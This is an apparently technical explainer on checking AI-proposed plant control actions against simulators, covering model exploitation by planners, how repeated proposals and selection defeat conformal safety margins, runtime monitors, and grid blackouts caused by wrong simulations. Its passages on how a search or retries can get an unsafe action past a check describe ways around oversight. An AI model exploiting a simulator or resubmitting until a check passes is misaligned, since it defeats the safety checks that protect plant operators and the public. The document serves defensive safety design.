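In model-based reinforcement learning, an AI learns a model of its surroundings and searches that model for behaviour that scores well. A long search can find behaviour that scores well only because the model is wrong, even if the AI has no intent to deceive. Researchers call this *model exploitation*.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect of repeated proposals with DINO-WM, a published world model, on a task in which a simulated agent had to get through a door between two rooms. In each round, the planner tried 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the best predicted results and based the next round on them. The researchers also carried out the current plan after each round. The predicted results kept improving, but the share of plans that reached the goal peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and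 28% after 60. The planner solved 122 problems at some point, but its plan after 30 rounds failed on 64 of them.

The cause was a labelling error. In the training images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The model therefore underestimated how far actions would move the agent, and the search chose actions that were too large. The model's error on validation data looked normal, and its predicted score was no better than chance at separating failed plans from successful ones.

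Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, while the other six lost at most 8%. Replanning can hide these losses. Success on the door task reached 88% when the agent could make a second plan and each search stopped after ten rounds.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some exploitation is almost unavoidable. If an AI can vary its action probabilities continuously, and the model and reality do not rank all behaviours identically, the model ranks some pair of behaviours in the wrong order. (The theorem excludes cases in which behaviour makes no difference to the score.) The disagreement may be tiny, and a second theorem limits it. Let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and reality give to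 any set of next states. Then the model and reality cannot rank two behaviours in opposite orders by more than ε each, as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With ε = 1 and δ = 1%, H is 11 steps. Cutting δ to 0.25% extends H only to 21 steps. The proofs cover systems with a finite number of states, so they don't apply directly to a reactor's continuous temperatures.

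Model exploitation remained an open problem in 2026. *RENEW* (2026) calls it the "central vulnerability" of model-based reinforcement learning. However, *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only a small gap between predicted and actual scores on one simulated task, probably because the method used a short horizon and replanned at every step. A check that approves a feed increase based on a 20-minute rollout has neither advantage.

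A language model with four attempts searches far less than a planner that tries 9,000 action sequences. But if developers trained the model using the simulator's assessments as the reward, the training could amount to a search on that scale.

### Why selection breaks conformal guarantees

A conformal margin holds if the new error resembles the calibration errors. This condition fails when the AI chooses a proposal for its low predicted peak, because the simulator is more likely to have greatly underestimated that proposal's peak than an ordinary one's.

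For example, *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calibrates a robot's check so that the probability of accepting an action that would cause a spill is at most α. This bound covers an action generated in the same way as the calibration data, so it would no longer apply if the robot kept proposing actions until one passed.

The loss of coverage can be large. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an analysis of drug-discovery data in which a method with a nominal miss rate of 1% was wrong about more than 30% of the compounds it confidently labelled active. To fix this, Jin and Ren calibrate only on past cases that the same procedure would have selected, which restores the guarantee for selected cases.

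This remedy requires much more data. If one past run in ten qualifies, engineers need about 190 runs to get the 19 required for a 5% miss rate. For a best-of-ten procedure, engineers can ask the AI for ten candidates at each recorded starting point, but plant records contain only the outcome of the action operators took. The plant would have to carry out the actions the procedure selects, under a more cautious temporary rule, before engineers could calibrate on them.

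*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead limits how far an AI's behaviour can depart from a policy already known to be safe. It caps the ratio between the probability that the new policy chooses an action and the probability that the safe policy does, and uses data from the safe policy to set the cap. This keeps the average risk below a chosen level. But an action that the safe policy would never take stays forbidden under any cap, even if it would prevent a plant shutdown.

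### Recalibrating as behaviour changes

Recalibration can change the behaviour that engineers are trying to measure. If they widen the margin, for example, an AI may propose different actions with errors that the calibration data do not represent. Two papers from November 2025 studied this feedback in moving vehicles and robots, where a more cautious controller changes how others around it act.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, simulated vehicles that predicted and avoided one another. With three vehicles and a target miss rate of 10%, calibrating once gave a miss rate of 40.4%. Recalibrating after each change in behaviour, over four rounds, reduced this to 11.0%. Retraining the predictor as well reduced it to 7.1% and raised the share of successful trips from 88.5% to 97%. With two vehicles, calibrating once instead gave a miss rate of 0.3%, well below the 15% target,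 and the vehicles sometimes blocked each other.

The margins settle if each change in the margin leads to a smaller change in the next one. With three vehicles and no retraining, however, the margins began to shift again when the researchers ran more rounds.

Recalibration also comes too late to protect the first actions under a new policy. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, simulated a car and a pedestrian, with a target of keeping 90% of the pedestrian's paths within the margin. When they used each round's margin unchanged in the next round, the share fell to near zero in the early rounds. Their method adds an allowance for the planned change in behaviour:

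next margin = margin measured now + β × size of the change in behaviour

Here β is the largest shift in the pedestrian's path that a unit change in the car's behaviour can cause. With this allowance, the share stayed at the target. A follow-up, *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), also adds an allowance before applying a threshold to a new policy.

Both 2025 papers relied on simulated runs, which are quick to generate. Binny and Dixit used 250 calibration runs per round, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues used 200 to 1,000. A real reactor with two feed increases a day would take about four months to produce 250 runs, and its cooling coil could get dirty in that time.

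### Fewer attempts and wider margins

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of attempts and divide the permitted risk among them. To keep the total risk at 5%, each of four attempts is allowed 1.25%, which raises the reactor's margin from 6.6 to 9.0 °C. With ten attempts, each is allowed 0.5% and the margin is 10.3 °C. The check would then accept peaks only up to 139.7 °C, just below the reactor's normal temperature. A conformal margin would need at least 79 calibration runs for four attempts and 199 for ten, compared with 19 for a single attempt.

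Dividing the risk among the attempts works whether or not their errors are correlated, as long as each attempt stays within its own error rate. Detailed feedback can push an attempt above that rate by showing the AI which changes lower the predicted peak. A low limit on retries may prevent few recoveries, because the models in the stuck-valve tests either recovered within a few retries or not at all.

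When errors are largely shared, dividing the risk makes the margin wider than necessary. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) sets one margin from the largest underestimate across all the proposals. For ten reactor proposals, that margin would be about 10.3 °C if the errors were independent but only 6.6 °C if they were identical. The guarantee is exact only in the limit of unlimited data, and engineers would need to know how the proposals' errors vary together.

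### Penalising disagreement among models

Another approach is to train several models on different samples of the data and distrust predictions where the models disagree. In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) stop a rollout when disagreement is too high at one step or has built up over many. They report that a small one-wheeled robot trained this way outperformed a model predictive controller after 11 minutes of real-world practice.

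The method assumes that the models are right on average wherever they agree, but models that learn from the same wrong labels, or from the same clean-coil data, can agree on the same wrong answer. On the door task, penalizing disagreement among five models raised success from 39% to 61%, while correcting the labels raised it to 82%.

Tian and colleagues did better with a "round-trip check". A small network estimates which actions would have produced the predicted states, and the planner penalises plans whose actions do not match those estimates. This raised success to 76% without correcting the labels and added only 0.2% to the planning time. The check did not significantly help the six planners that had seldom lost a solved problem.

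### A final test on a second simulator

A second simulator can test the proposal selected using the first. Suppose its errors are independent of the first simulator's and it has its own 95% margin. If ten proposals all have a true peak of 150 °C, the chance that at least one passes the first check is 40.1%. The selected proposal then has a 5% chance of passing the second, so the chance of passing both is about 2%.

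That figure applies only if the AI gets one final test. If it can respond to each refusal with another set of ten, up to ten times, the chance rises to about 18%. The second simulator should therefore give the AI no detailed feedback, and a refusal should normally lead to the fallback.

Making two simulators independent takes more than separate software. If both start from the same faulty pressure reading, or both leave out weeping in the distillation column, they can approve the same unsafe action. Separate data may not be enough either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that estimates of a chosen policy's benefits can remain far too optimistic even when the model is accurate and of the right type, the data come from random assignment, and analysts split their sample. A useful second simulator needs different equations,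 developers and numerical methods, and its own estimate of the plant's state, preferably from different instruments.

The plant's owner has to pay for both simulators and keep both up to date. The second can be slower because it runs only once per decision, but its running time still delays the command. Requiring an action to pass both checks also rejects more safe actions. With the original 6.6 °C margin, an action with a true peak of 140 °C passes one check about 80% of the time but passes two independent checks only about 65% of the time.

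## Comparing prediction with reality while the action runs

After the check has approved an action, the rollout still predicts what the instruments should read while the action runs. If the readings diverge from that prediction, the simulator is wrong about something, and there may still be time to stop. Vyas and colleagues recommend adding this monitoring for slow actions, such as gradual setpoint changes. The simulator computes the rollout once, before the action, and the comparison continues until the action ends.

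For the feed increase, the comparison has four steps:

1. Align the times. The predicted path starts when the feed valve moves, which may be some time after the approval. If the temperature is rising by 1 °C a minute, a one-minute misalignment creates a false gap of 1 °C.
2. Compute the gap between measured and predicted values, keeping its sign. Do the same for valve positions.
3. Compare the gap with the error expected at that horizon. A gap of 2 °C may be normal after 16 minutes and alarming after four.
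4. Decide whether to continue, hold the action where it is, or reverse it.

In the earlier dirty-coil case, the predicted peak is 142 °C and the real peak is 151 °C. The software compares predicted and measured temperatures every four minutes.

| Minute | Predicted | Measured | Gap | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 140.7 °C | 141.2 °C | 0.5 °C | 0.8 °C |
| 8 | 141.2 °C | 143.3 °C | 2.1 °C | 1.5 °C |
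| 12 | 141.6 °C | 146.0 °C | 4.4 °C | 2.1 °C |
| 16 | 141.9 °C | 148.9 °C | 7.0 °C | 2.6 °C |

The gap first exceeds the expected error at minute 8, about ten minutes before the reactor would trip. If engineers doubled the thresholds to reduce false alarms, the alarm would come at minute 12.

Five comparisons per action, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, could interrupt up to a quarter of normal actions. Scoring each calibration run by its largest error avoids this, as it does for safety margins.

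A reactor that runs cooler than predicted should also trigger an alarm, because the extra feed may be collecting in the vessel without reacting and could later release its heat all at once.

### When a proof about the model still applies

The thresholds in the table come from past errors. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) instead derives the conditions to monitor from a safety proof.

In the running example, a controller measures the level x of a water tank at least once every ε seconds and chooses a net inflow f. If f is never more than (m − x)/ε, where m is the maximum level, the tank cannot overflow before the next measurement. A theorem prover can extend this argument to any number of cycles. But the proof concerns a tank whose level changes only through f, so it doesn't cover a real tank with a faulty valve.

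Checking that the level is below m would give the first warning when the tank was already overflowing. ModelPlex checks whether the model could have produced each new measurement. For the tank, the main conditions are

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

x_new = x + f·t, with 0 ≤ t ≤ ε

where t is the time since the last measurement and −1 is the fastest the tank can drain. While the conditions hold, the safety proof applies to what the real tank has done so far. When one fails, a fallback takes over. The theorem prover derives the conditions and proves them correct in advance, which leaves only simple arithmetic to do while the tank is running. A practical version also has to allow for sensor error, or the slightest noise would break the equality.

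ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor. A model monitor tests the latest measurement, as above. A controller monitor tests a command before it reaches the valve. A prediction monitor checks whether a deviation of up to a stated size could make the next period unsafe.

Mitsch and Platzer used the model and controller monitors in a simulation of a tank with a maximum level of 1, measured every 2 seconds. At 4 seconds, the controller monitor blocked an excessive inflow. At 12 seconds, an extra inflow of 0.05 per second began, which the model did not include. The controller monitor could not detect it because the command was acceptable. The model monitor detected it at the next measurement, after an extra 0.1 had flowed in.

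The fallback kept the tank safe only because the disturbance was small. If the controller had planned to fill the tank exactly to the top by 14 seconds, the tank would have overflowed before the model monitor could react. A prediction monitor guards against this by limiting the inflow in advance to (m − x)/ε − d, where d is the largest extra inflow it allows for. Mitsch and Platzer state that someone has to supply such a bound, because no monitor can guarantee safety if the real system may deviate from the model without limit.

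The method suits checks on AI-proposed actions because it works however the controller chose its command. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes using it with reinforcement learning, where the learning system can take only actions that the proof covers.

This monitoring method is harder to apply to a chemical plant. Mitsch and Platzer prove that monitors can be derived automatically for models whose differential equations have suitable solutions, but equations for temperature-dependent reactions generally lack them. Their case studies had at most 16 variables and other symbols, while the plant in *OperAItor* has 113 variables. Engineers could write a much simpler plant model with wide error bounds and use the monitor to detect when the model stops fitting, but such bounds would rule out many useful actions.

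### Drift that no single step reveals

A monitor that compares only the last two readings can miss a slow change. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, calculate how much it can miss. If a sensor may be wrong by up to Δ, two successive readings can differ from the predicted change by 2Δ with nothing amiss. A monitor that accepts every such difference may accept a total drift of

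2Δ(n + 1)

over n steps. For a thermometer accurate to 0.5 °C, that is 11 °C in ten one-minute steps. The reactor could go from 140 °C to its trip at 150 °C without any single step looking suspicious.

Their remedy is to track the range of true values consistent with all the readings so far. Suppose the model predicts a constant temperature, and a thermometer accurate to within 0.5 °C reads 140.0, 140.8 and 141.1 °C. The steps of 0.8 and 0.3 °C are both within the permitted 1 °C. But the first reading puts the true temperature between 139.5 and 140.5 °C, and the second narrows the range to 140.3–140.5 °C. The third puts it at 140.6 °C or higher, so no constant temperature fits all three readings, and the monitor raises an alarm.

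This check works only if the sensor stays within its stated accuracy. If the model is allowed some error, the range must also widen at each step, and drift smaller than the allowed error goes undetected.

Fouling can take weeks, far longer than any one action, so engineers should also keep a record of the gaps between predicted and measured temperatures from past actions. A single gap of half a degree means little. But if ten actions in a row end hotter than predicted, chance is a poor explanation, because errors equally likely to be positive or negative would all have the same sign only about 0.2% of the time.

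### Actions that cannot be undone

In ordinary software, a monitor can often stop a faulty program before it does more harm. With physical systems, Mitsch and Platzer wrote in 2018, "there is no way of reverting time and trying something else". They prove that a system can recover from a bad command if a fallback replaces the command before it takes effect. They prove a separate recovery result for physical behaviour that departs from the model, but it requires the fallback to act from the start of the departure, whereas a monitor can detect the departure only from a later measurement.

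A feed increase is partly reversible. Closing the valve stops new feed, but the feed already in the vessel will still react. Adding the wrong reagent or venting a tank cannot be reversed, so comparing prediction with measurement afterwards can only limit the consequences. For such actions, the margin applied before approval has to cover the whole prediction error.

When the process allows it, dividing an action into stages lets an operator test the simulator at lower risk. The operator could raise the feed by a fifth of the proposed amount, wait for the temperature to respond and compare it with the rollout before continuing. This first stage won't reveal errors that appear only at high feed rates, such as those caused by the cooling valve reaching its limit.

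### Margins that adapt to misses

Split conformal prediction sets a margin once, from old runs. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust it after every prediction. Let α be the target miss rate and α_t the rate the method currently uses to choose its margin. After each measurement,

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

where err_t is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. The next margin is the (1 − α_{t+1}) quantile of the past errors, so a lower α_{t+1} gives a wider margin.

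With a 10% target and a step size of 0.05, each miss lowers α_t by 4.5 percentage points and each hit raises it by 0.5 points. Three misses in a row take α_t from 10% to 5.5%, then 1%, then −3.5%. When α_t is below zero, the method makes the margin infinite, so the next prediction cannot miss.

This gives a bound that requires no assumption about the data. Because of the infinite margin below zero and a corresponding rule above 1, α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all T updates gives

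α_{T+1} − α₁ = γ × (Tα − number of misses)

and since the left side is limited, so is the difference between the actual miss rate and the target:

|miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

For 1,000 steps, with α₁ also at 10%, the right side is 0.95/50 = 0.019. The miss rate is therefore within 1.9 percentage points of the target, which means between 81 and 119 misses.

The bound is too loose to be of much use over a single action. For a 20-minute feed increase with one comparison a minute, T = 20 and the bound is 95 percentage points. Raising the step size to 0.5 reduces it to 14 points, but the margin would then swing widely after every hit or miss. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of only 0.005 in their experiments to keep α_t stable. They predicted stock-market volatility and found that the hit rate over 500-day windows stayed near its 90% target, even for the mortgage company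 Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed rule failed.

A method can also meet its long-run miss rate when its misses cluster together. Suppose the reactor runs steadily for three hours, with one check per minute, and the simulator's errors keep getting smaller. With a 10% target and a step size of 0.05, 180 hits in a row raise α_t from 10% to 100%, and the margin shrinks to almost nothing. Then the feed increase begins and the errors jump. In the worst case, the method misses 23 times in a row before its margin becomes infinite, and those 23 minutes are longer than the whole action. The miss rate over the full 203 minutes is still 11%, close to the target.

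This is an extreme case, but it has a realistic cause. Quiet operation produces many easy predictions. The hard ones come during large actions and faults, when the plant is also most likely to be near a limit, yet the guarantee counts both kinds equally. Operators could reduce the problem by setting a minimum below which the margin cannot shrink during quiet periods, and by keeping separate records for each type of action.

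### A filter that responds to its own mistakes

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) applies adaptive conformal inference to robots that rely on a learned world model. The model predicts the next latent, a compressed version of the camera images. When the next image arrives, the method measures the distance between the predicted latent and the one inferred from the image. It uses these distances to set a radius around its predictions, and enlarges the radius when an inferred latent falls outside it.

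Before each action, the filter searches every latent within that radius of the model's next prediction for the one with the lowest safety score. If that score is above a threshold, the robot proceeds. Otherwise, a separate safety policy takes over. The filter becomes more cautious as the model's predictions get worse. Cao and Bansal cap the radius because latents too far from the prediction may not correspond to any physical situation. The radius starts at the cap because the filter has not yet measured any prediction errors.

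They first tested the filter on a simulated car that had to avoid obstacles. They trained the world model on 1,500 runs on a normal surface, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. They compared the filter with three others: LatentSafe, which does not adapt; UNISafe, which treats a state as unsafe when the models in an ensemble disagree about it; and ACoFi, which adapts to inconsistencies in its own safety scores.

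In the run they analyse, all three of these filters let the car hit an obstacle. The ensemble's disagreement stayed below its alarm threshold until the collision, and a map of its scores showed no noticeable difference between the slippery zone and the rest of the track. Every member of the ensemble had learned from the same normal surface, so they all predicted the same wrong speed. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because it compared two estimates from the faulty model. The distance between predicted and observed latents rose sharply on entry, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered away in time.

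Disagreement can be measured before the robot acts, but a prediction error appears only afterwards. The car had to enter the slippery zone before the filter could respond, so an obstacle just inside the zone might have left too little time.

The second test used a simulated robot arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The training data had 1,714 safe runs and 1,286 failures. With only the model's natural errors, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others'. Cao and Bansal then made the model worse by halving or doubling its time step or by feeding it images two or four steps old. Under these conditions, the new filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe or ACoFi. UNISafe had even fewer failures, but it often stalled without finishing the task because its ensemble disagreed so often in this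 more complicated setting. In the earlier test, the ensemble had disagreed too little to warn of the slippery surface.

In the hardware test, a robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The test covered three conditions, which were ordinary throws, throws with a sudden jerk, and throws with images that were ten steps (two-thirds of a second) old. For each condition, the researchers recorded 20 runs that would fail and 20 that would succeed, then replayed them with each of the four filters, for a total of 480 runs.

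In ordinary conditions, all the filters rescued many of the failing runs. With the sudden jerk, LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new filter still did well. With old images, the best of the other filters rescued half as many runs as the new one. Each rescue comparison used 20 recorded runs, and the replays did not test whether the robot could resume its task after a rescue. The new filter needed about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others but within the 67 available.

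Cao and Bansal say that their method is reactive and offers no formal safety guarantee. Their theorem only limits how often the latent error exceeds the capped radius. With the hardware test's settings, over a 10-second run of 150 steps, it allows this in up to 56% of steps, and that limit holds with a probability of only 75%. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not be true once the filter starts making recovery movements that those runs did not contain. The evidence for the filter is therefore experimental.

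The comparison also depends on what the latent contains. If the network that encodes the images leaves out an obstacle, it will be missing from both the predicted and the observed latent, and the gap between them can stay small. A plant monitor has the same weakness when a faulty sensor feeds both the simulator and the comparison.

### Adapting over a whole horizon

Cao and Bansal's radius covers the next step. A controller that plans ten steps ahead needs a bound for all ten, but it cannot score that prediction until the ten steps are over. SI-OCP, the method in Cherenson and Panagou's *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026), handles the delay by keeping ten separate thresholds and updating them in turn, each after its own ten-step result is available.

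The score for each horizon is the largest movement that the model fails to explain over any part of it:

S = largest value of |actual change in state − change predicted by the model|

Using changes in state avoids the need to measure accelerations directly, which the test aircraft could not do. After each result, the threshold q rises by η(1 − α) if S exceeded it and falls by ηα if not, where η is the step size. The method then converts q into a bound on the disturbance, using an assumed limit on how fast the disturbance can change.

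In the test, a simulated quadcopter had to fly between obstacles in changing wind while a neural network learned the wind's effects. The SI-OCP bound was meant to cover the true disturbance 90% of the time. It covered it 98.77% of the time, and the quadcopter got through a narrow gap. A controller with a more conventional disturbance estimate covered it only 50% of the time and hit an obstacle. When the researchers switched off the network's learning, the SI-OCP bound still had 94.0% coverage, but the disturbance was larger, and the wider margin kept the quadcopter out of the gap.

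The theoretical guarantee holds only as time goes to infinity. The flight had 5 seconds to reach its goal, with 20 control steps per second, so each threshold changed only about nine times. The guarantee also assumes that the controller can always find a safe input under the current margin, and that the disturbance never changes abruptly, as it would if a valve jammed.

For a reactor with a 20-minute horizon and one-minute steps, the method would keep 20 thresholds and change each once every 20 minutes. The first full result from a feed increase would arrive as the increase ended. SI-OCP could improve the margin for later actions, but the decision to stop the current one would still depend on the minute-by-minute comparison.

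### A fallback that is still reachable

An alarm is useful only if there is still time to make the plant safe. In the dirty-coil example, suppose the temperature rises another 3 °C after the feed valve closes, as the remaining feed reacts. The valve must close before the reactor reaches 147 °C, at about 13.4 minutes. The alarm at minute 8 leaves more than five minutes to close it. Doubling the thresholds delays the alarm to minute 12, which leaves less than a minute and a half, although the trip is still six minutes away.

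Every step from the alarm to the valve moving has to fit into that time. If the system asks the AI for a new plan and spends six minutes simulating it, even the earlier alarm is too late. The fallback should therefore be ready before the action begins and start without asking the AI for another plan.

The 3 °C figure is a prediction from the simulator that the alarm has just shown to be wrong. With a dirty coil, the temperature may rise by 5 °C after the valve closes, which brings the deadline forward to about 10.5 minutes. Engineers should test the fallback with the faults that could plausibly trigger it, including reduced cooling. The fallback should also avoid relying on the equipment under suspicion, so full cooling is a poor choice if a cooling failure is the most likely cause of the alarm.

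The software can recalculate the deadline for starting the fallback as the action runs. After each measurement, it simulates the fallback from the current state under pessimistic assumptions, and starts the fallback if waiting for the next measurement would leave too little room. This can happen before the gap between prediction and measurement is large enough to raise an alarm. Similarly, a prediction monitor limits the inflow to a tank even while the tank still matches its model.

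Holding or reversing the action is not always safe. If the action was to start a standby pump after the duty pump failed, reversing it would bring back the original emergency. In Cao and Bansal's arm test, the safety policy had to take over while the arm could still withdraw from the vase. In the run they show, LatentSafe intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover. Cao and Bansal's own filter acted earlier, but some episodes were left unfinished because the ordinary policy had never learned to resume from where the safety policy left the arm. A plant's fallback also needs a planned way back to normal operation, or operators will be tempted to delay using it.

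## Power-grid cases in which the simulation was wrong

For decades, grid operators have simulated outages and switching before acting. Control-room software calculates from the grid's present state what would happen if a particular line or power station failed. Engineers run more detailed simulations to decide how much power one region may safely send to another. Instruments also record the grid's voltages, power flows and frequency, so after a blackout investigators can repeat the simulation and compare it with the recordings. That comparison with a real system was impossible in the experiments where the "plant" was itself a simulation.

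No AI proposed any action in the cases below, so nothing in them corresponds to a planner that searches for the simulator's mistakes. They are still relevant because they show how a simulator that engineers relied on came to be wrong, and why nobody noticed in time. Investigators studied these events because something had failed, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often grid simulations are right.

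### The western North American outage of 1996

On 10 August 1996, the western North American power grid split into four islands. *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999) reports a loss of 30,390 MW of load and 7.49 million customers. Kosterev and his colleagues tested whether the standard simulation model that the region's utilities used for planning and operations could reproduce the event.

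At 15:42, a line in the Pacific Northwest carrying 1,300 MW sagged too close to a tree and tripped. Its power moved to other lines, and voltages nearby fell. Five minutes later, two more lines failed, and thirteen generators at the McNary power plant began to trip one after another because their protection malfunctioned. Power surged back and forth between regions about once every four seconds. Within 75 seconds, the lines between Oregon and California had disconnected.

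Such surges occur because generators in one part of a large grid can swing against those in another. The damping ratio ζ describes what happens to the swing. Each cycle multiplies its size by

exp(−2πζ / √(1 − ζ²))

so the swing dies out if ζ is positive, persists if ζ is zero and grows if ζ is negative. In the recordings, ζ was near zero when the swing began and had fallen to −7.62% by the end. At that value, the swing grows by 62% in every 4.6-second cycle.

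Kosterev and colleagues started the simulation from accurate power flows and fed in the real sequence of failures. The standard model still predicted a stable, well-damped grid. The simulated voltages did not decay, and the simulated frequency dip after the McNary generators tripped was only 60% of the real one. If that error were typical, a check that predicted a dip of 0.3 Hz would have to allow for 0.5 Hz.

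The researchers made five changes to the model:

1. They replaced a simplified model of the high-voltage direct-current line to southern California. The old model held the line's power constant. On the real line, the converters reached their limits as voltages fell, and the line's power began to swing too.
2. They added automatic generation control, a central system that raises the output of selected plants to restore frequency and scheduled flows. Engineers usually leave it out of such simulations. On the day, it sent more power over lines that were already under stress.
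3. They switched off the speed controls of large steam turbines. The old model let these turbines raise their output as soon as frequency fell, but some real ones take minutes to respond. With this change, the simulated frequency dip closely matched the recording.
4. They added the voltage controls and limiters at generators along the lower Columbia River, which restricted how much those generators could support the falling voltages.
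5. They changed how customers' equipment responds to voltage, adding electric motors to represent the air conditioning and irrigation in use on a Saturday in August.

Four of the five changes concern automatic controls. Including controllers in a rollout can keep its errors small, but here the simulated controllers did not behave like the real ones, and the rollout gave the wrong result for whether the grid was stable. The error came from the model, not from the false damping that some numerical methods add, so shorter time steps would not have fixed it.

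The standard model's errors were hard to see in ordinary operation, when nothing disturbs the grid enough to reveal how it is damped. But *Review of Recent Reliability Issues and System Events* (Hauer and Dagle, 1999) found that the regional coordinating council had in earlier years received reports of every technical problem identified after the outage. The member utilities had been cutting back on planning, and the council had lost its "collective memory" of the problems.

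### Validation by damping and frequency

To compare the corrected model with the recordings, Kosterev and colleagues did not rely on the average gap between two curves. They used Prony analysis, which fits growing or shrinking waves to a stretch of data and gives the frequency and damping of each. They did this for both the recorded and the simulated voltage at one substation:

| Stage | Recorded | Corrected simulation |
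|---|---|---|
| Start of the swing | 0.266 Hz, damping near 0% | 0.247 Hz, damping 0% |
| After plants raised their output | 0.242 Hz, −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, −2.62% |
| Just before the break-up | 0.217 Hz, −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, −6.35% |

A point-by-point error measure could have made this simulation look useless. Two equal swings at 0.217 and 0.208 Hz that start together are in opposite phase after about 56 seconds. The predicted swing is then further from the real one than a flat line would be, even though a flat line would not show the dangerous swing. The researchers also checked average voltages and flows, the behaviour of the direct-current line, and whether different parts of the grid swung in the right order.

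The remaining error is on the unsafe side. At the final stage, the real swing would grow about 3.5-fold in 12 seconds, and the simulated one about 2.7-fold. The difference matters little for deciding whether the grid is stable, but more for estimating how long operators have to act.

The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers fitted the model to the event it reproduced. After the first four changes, the simulated grid still had too much damping, so the researchers adjusted the loads to improve the match. The new loads are plausible for a hot weekend, but other errors could have produced the same excess damping. Utilities adopted the changes on an interim basis to study how much power they could transfer.

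A similar error appeared four years later, on 4 August 2000, when an oscillation separated Alberta from the rest of the western grid. NASPI's *Model Validation Technical Workshop* (2013), a summary of a meeting of grid engineers, reports that simulations had led planners to expect the oscillation to die out. Any corrections those simulations included were not enough.

Engineers can also run this kind of test on smaller disturbances, which happen far more often than blackouts, because synchronised instruments now record how individual power plants respond. The Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the Northwest's transmission, used such recordings to check its plant models. It could check them up to ten times a year, while the standards of the time required a check only once every ten years. The recordings also showed that a stabiliser at a large hydropower generator had failed.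 Without them, a simulator would have continued to model the stabiliser as working.

One participant at the workshop stressed that models tested against several disturbances do better than those tested against one. Another warned that small discrepancies in individual models can add up to a large error for the whole grid. A simulator that passed its test years ago may therefore no longer match the grid, even if no single change since then looked important.

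### The blackout of August 2003

The 1996 simulation started from the right state but modeled the dynamics incorrectly. In 2003, a regional coordinator had the opposite problem, an incorrect starting state. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimates that the blackout of 14 August 2003 affected an area with 50 million people and 61,800 MW of load, in eight US states and Ontario.

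The blackout started in northern Ohio. MISO, the organisation that coordinated reliability across much of the Midwest, normally ran a state estimator every five minutes. Its contingency analysis then simulated possible failures from the estimated state. For nearly four hours before the blackout, these tools were effectively out of service:

- At about 12:15, the estimator gave a result that disagreed badly with the measurements. A line in Indiana had failed, but nobody had yet set up the automatic link that would report its status to the software.
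- An analyst corrected the status and had both tools working by 13:07, but forgot to switch the automatic five-minute runs back on before going to lunch.
- At 14:02, a second line tripped, this time in southern Ohio. The software still treated it as in service.
- At about 14:40, staff noticed that the estimator was not running and restarted it, but it could not find a solution. At 15:09, an operator mistakenly told the engineer that the second line was in service.
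- At about 15:29, the operator phoned the neighbouring coordinator and learned that the line was out. The contingency analysis worked again at 15:41, and both tools were back to automatic operation at 16:04.

The uncontrollable cascade began two minutes later. The investigators found that the line in southern Ohio had no significant electrical effect on the area where the blackout started, and that it mattered only because its wrong status stopped the estimator from working.

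A working tool could have given useful warning. A large generating unit near Cleveland tripped at 13:31, and from then on the loss of one more major line could overload others. That line failed at 15:05. By 15:46, only disconnecting at least 1,500 MW of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout, and even that may have been too late. The investigators identified the danger when they ran simulations with the correct line statuses.

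MISO's failure was only one factor. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, the local utility, had stopped working shortly after 14:14, and its operators did not know. The investigators considered this loss of awareness and the contact between power lines and overgrown trees more important than the earlier electrical conditions.

The estimator failed in a way that is somewhat encouraging for pre-execution checks. Its model still included a line that was out of service, so it could not reconcile the measured flows with the model and returned no solution instead of a wrong one that looked valid. A check that gets no valid starting state can refuse every proposal, but in Ohio doing nothing was already unsafe. The fallback would have had to include finding out what was wrong and asking someone with a working view of the grid.

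FirstEnergy's minimum voltage limit, 90% of normal, was also too low to be safe even with an accurate simulator. The investigators calculated that if the Perry nuclear plant had tripped after the 15:05 line failure, one substation would have been on the verge of voltage collapse at 92.5% of normal. An accurate prediction of 93% would then have passed the limit by three percentage points, even though the voltage would have been only half a point above collapse.

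### Solar and wind plants that cut their output

Solar plants, batteries and many wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices whose behaviour depends largely on software. When a short circuit disturbs the voltage, these plants should stay connected while breakers isolate the fault. Since 2016, many have instead disconnected or reduced their output.

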